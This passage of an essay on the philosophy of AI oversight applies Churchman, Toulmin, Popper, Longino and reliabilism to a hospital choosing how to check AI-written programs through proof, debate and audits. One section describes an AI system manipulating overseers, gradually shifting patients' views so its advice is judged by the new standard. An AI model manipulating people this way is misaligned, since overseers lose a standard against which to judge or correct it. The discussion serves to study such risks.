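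A proof checker would confirm the arithmetic, and a panel that saw only the totals would probably agree with the conclusion. A second analysis that separated mild from severe cases would find no effect. If nobody had recorded severity, further analysis of the same data might not help, and the hospital would need a randomized trial of the drug. Doctors might also dispute whether fewer readmissions mean healthier patients. Under the rule, the hospital would use proof for the arithmetic, several models for the choice of comparison, and dialectic for the dispute about health. But it could follow the rule without noticing that severity is missing from the data. A Singerian inquirer would at least look for such a variable.

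The philosopher Stephen Toulmin also held that standards of argument vary by field. As *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I* (Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues) summarises his view, a scientist can support a finding by showing that the study followed good practice for replication, a mathematician may use software to verify a proof, and financiers rely on simulations and past performance. This supports matching methods to problems, but it suggests that the right method depends as much on what people in each field have learned about their errors as on how well-structured the problem is.

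### Questions without agreed answers

Suppose, finally, that the hospital must decide whether surgeons may read psychiatric notes without the patient's consent. The debate sketch avoids such questions by limiting the system to research that involves no value judgements. Mitroff and Turoff would recommend dialectic, which could well help, for instance by revealing that one side is worried about drug interactions and the other about prejudice. But it is unclear whether a judge's decision here can be right or wrong, as it can in a debate about a leak.

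Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, considers questions that may have no correct answer. He describes much of philosophy as deciding how to extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. Philosophers compare general principles with their judgements about particular cases and revise either until the two fit, a state they call reflective equilibrium, but different people can reach different equilibria. For example, there may be no single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to the question of whether pigs may be used in medical experiments. We may still care a great deal how an AI system extends them, because we want it to reason the way we do.

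Carlsmith therefore wants AI systems to do "human-like" philosophy, which may differ from objectively correct philosophy, if there is such a thing. He acknowledges that humans also differ among themselves, and compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow to the question of whom it should be aligned with. He leaves both questions open. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to be able to do human-like philosophy, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it.

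Carlsmith thinks most mistakes of this kind would not be catastrophic, and that a well-behaved system could often ask people when it was unsure. He considers manipulation more urgent because people will probably use advanced AI to study alignment, and those systems will be in a position to manipulate them. People cannot rely on the systems to work out what counts as manipulation unless the systems already avoid the worst kinds.

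Manipulation can damage oversight of values by changing the standard used to judge an AI system. If the system persuades the hospital's reviewers that a leaky program is safe, the program still leaks, and somebody may discover it. But if it gradually persuades patients not to mind who reads their notes, the hospital may then judge the system's advice by the patients' new opinion. The ratio that measures a verdict's worth can't be used here, because it compares sound answers with flawed ones and nobody can independently label the answers. The hospital can check who took part in the decision, whether opponents got a reply, and how much the system shaped the discussion. These checks would not show that the decision was right, but they could reveal that the patients had not really made it.

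### Who observes the observer?

Somebody must also judge whether those checks were fair. In the 1966 chapter on Hegel, Churchman says this problem affects every observation, and considers three authorities who might solve it. Other experts can vouch for an expert, auditors for a company's accounts, and a whole community for undisputed facts. But none can help with the most important questions, because there are no experts in moral matters, no auditors of the good that philanthropy does, and no general agreement on what causes war and poverty.

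If Smith vouches for Jones and Brown vouches for Smith, someone must then vouch for Brown, and the search for an authority never ends. If Jones vouches for Smith instead, the search is circular. Churchman considers a practical solution: trust an expert whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Checking a doctor's advice yourself would take years of medical training, so trusting the doctor is usually easier. But this test requires knowing the cost of trust, and even simple costs depend on the whole system around them. A firm's records may show what it pays for emergency deliveries, but not that it could avoid most of those payments by controlling its own supplier.

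One way to stop the regress is to rely on a checker small enough for people to examine thoroughly. Lean's kernel is such a checker for proofs, and the last step of a recursive debate serves the same purpose for arguments, since the judge rules on only that small step. This greatly reduces what people have to trust, but they still have to determine whether they have proved the right statement and, in a debate, judge the last step.

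Another way is to fix a standard by convention. The customer and the grocer can end their quarrel over the sugar because both accept the national standard of weight. The hospital can likewise decide what counts as a psychiatric record without discovering whether the definition is true. But a convention cannot settle whether a clerk has read such a record. Churchman objects that unsupervised agreement turns facts into conventions, which in a computer anyone could change by rewriting the program. Several debate theorems carry this risk because they define the correct answer as the one the raters give.

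The remaining option is mutual checking with no final authority. For example, Lean's alternative kernels check the same proofs, and two review teams can search for leaks the other missed. Churchman regards the Lockean community as an attempt to build a circle that is not vicious, like the checks and balances of a constitution, but he doubts that agreement among interested parties makes their beliefs objective. Singer accepts the regress and considers it progress, because each correction points towards something more accurate even though no observer is the last.

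That is more convincing if the corrections keep finding errors. Suppose 20 of every 100 programs leak, and five of those have leaks that no auditor can recognise. Each audit finds, on average, 80 per cent of the other leaky programs that remain. The first finds 12, the second 2.4 and the third about 0.5. More audits of the same kind will never find the five with unrecognisable leaks, so the hospital should stop adding auditors after the second or third and spend the money on a different kind of check. Churchman would probably have agreed, since he suggests that a mind which balances the risk of bias against the cost of removing it is more objective than one that spares no expense.

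### Rival accounts of justification

Churchman's five designs leave out several influential theories of knowledge. The philosopher of science Karl Popper denied that successful predictions make a theory probable. In his view, a theory earns respect by surviving serious attempts to refute it, meaning tests it would probably fail if it were false. Searching every disk for an invented patient's diagnosis is therefore a better test than a week of normal use.

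Popper, unlike the Hegelian design, explains why a critic can be useful without defending an alternative. The AI critics that attacked a single solution were critics of this kind, as were the devil's advocates in human groups. Bricman and colleagues describe a related measure, "bounded defensibility", which is how much computing power it takes to defeat a set of arguments. HAWK, for example, withstood its expert reviewers but not an AI model. Popper refused to infer future reliability from past survival, which is a problem for a hospital manager who has to decide how likely a leak is.

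Helen Longino, also a philosopher of science, asks what makes a community's agreement worth having. She requires public places for criticism, a willingness to change in response to it, shared standards that critics can appeal to, and intellectual authority that depends on competence rather than power. The Lockean design includes a community with common labels but gives much less guidance on how its members should treat dissent. Longino's conditions explain why it matters that majority labelling discards the dissenters' reasons, and why a ward clerk who reports a leak should get an answer from the software department. The condition about authority is harder to apply when one participant is an AI system that knows far more than the rest. The others would waste its knowledge if they ignored its competence, but deferring to it would make criticism pointless.

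Coherence theories hold that beliefs support one another as parts of a whole, without a foundation, whereas in Leibnizian inquiry support runs from axioms to conclusions. Mutual support explains how the existence of Axiom's proof could be evidence that the theorem's definitions were right, although the proof depends on those definitions. Reflective equilibrium is also a coherence method. In AI, Bricman and colleagues use coherence to score debates, so that a statement's strength depends on its place in the network of arguments. UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* lists "consistency training", which needs no human labels, as a form of scalable oversight. A coherent account may still be false, as a Leibnizian fact net may be, and this matters more when the account comes from an AI system that can adjust every part of it to fit.

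Reliabilism is the most direct challenge to Churchman's scheme. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not anyone understands the process. This explains why forecasters can trust DeepMind's hurricane model without understanding how it produces its forecasts. The ratio of acceptance rates is a reliabilist measure, since it doesn't depend on how a judge reaches a verdict. If the hospital knew this ratio for every method, it would have little reason to consider which philosopher each method resembled.

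But a track record covers a particular set of cases. A reviewer may have a good record on programs in general, a poor one on flawed programs and a worse one on those that skip the check on stored copies. Philosophers call the choice among such records the generality problem, and the hospital faces it whenever a new AI system writes a new kind of program. Until it has a record for that kind, it has to predict how each method will fail from the way the method works. Churchman's typology can help with that, though it isn't a complete theory of justification. A unanimous vote may rest on a shared mistake, a proof may rely on a specification with a missing clause, and a program's defender may win a debate because the opponent was weak.
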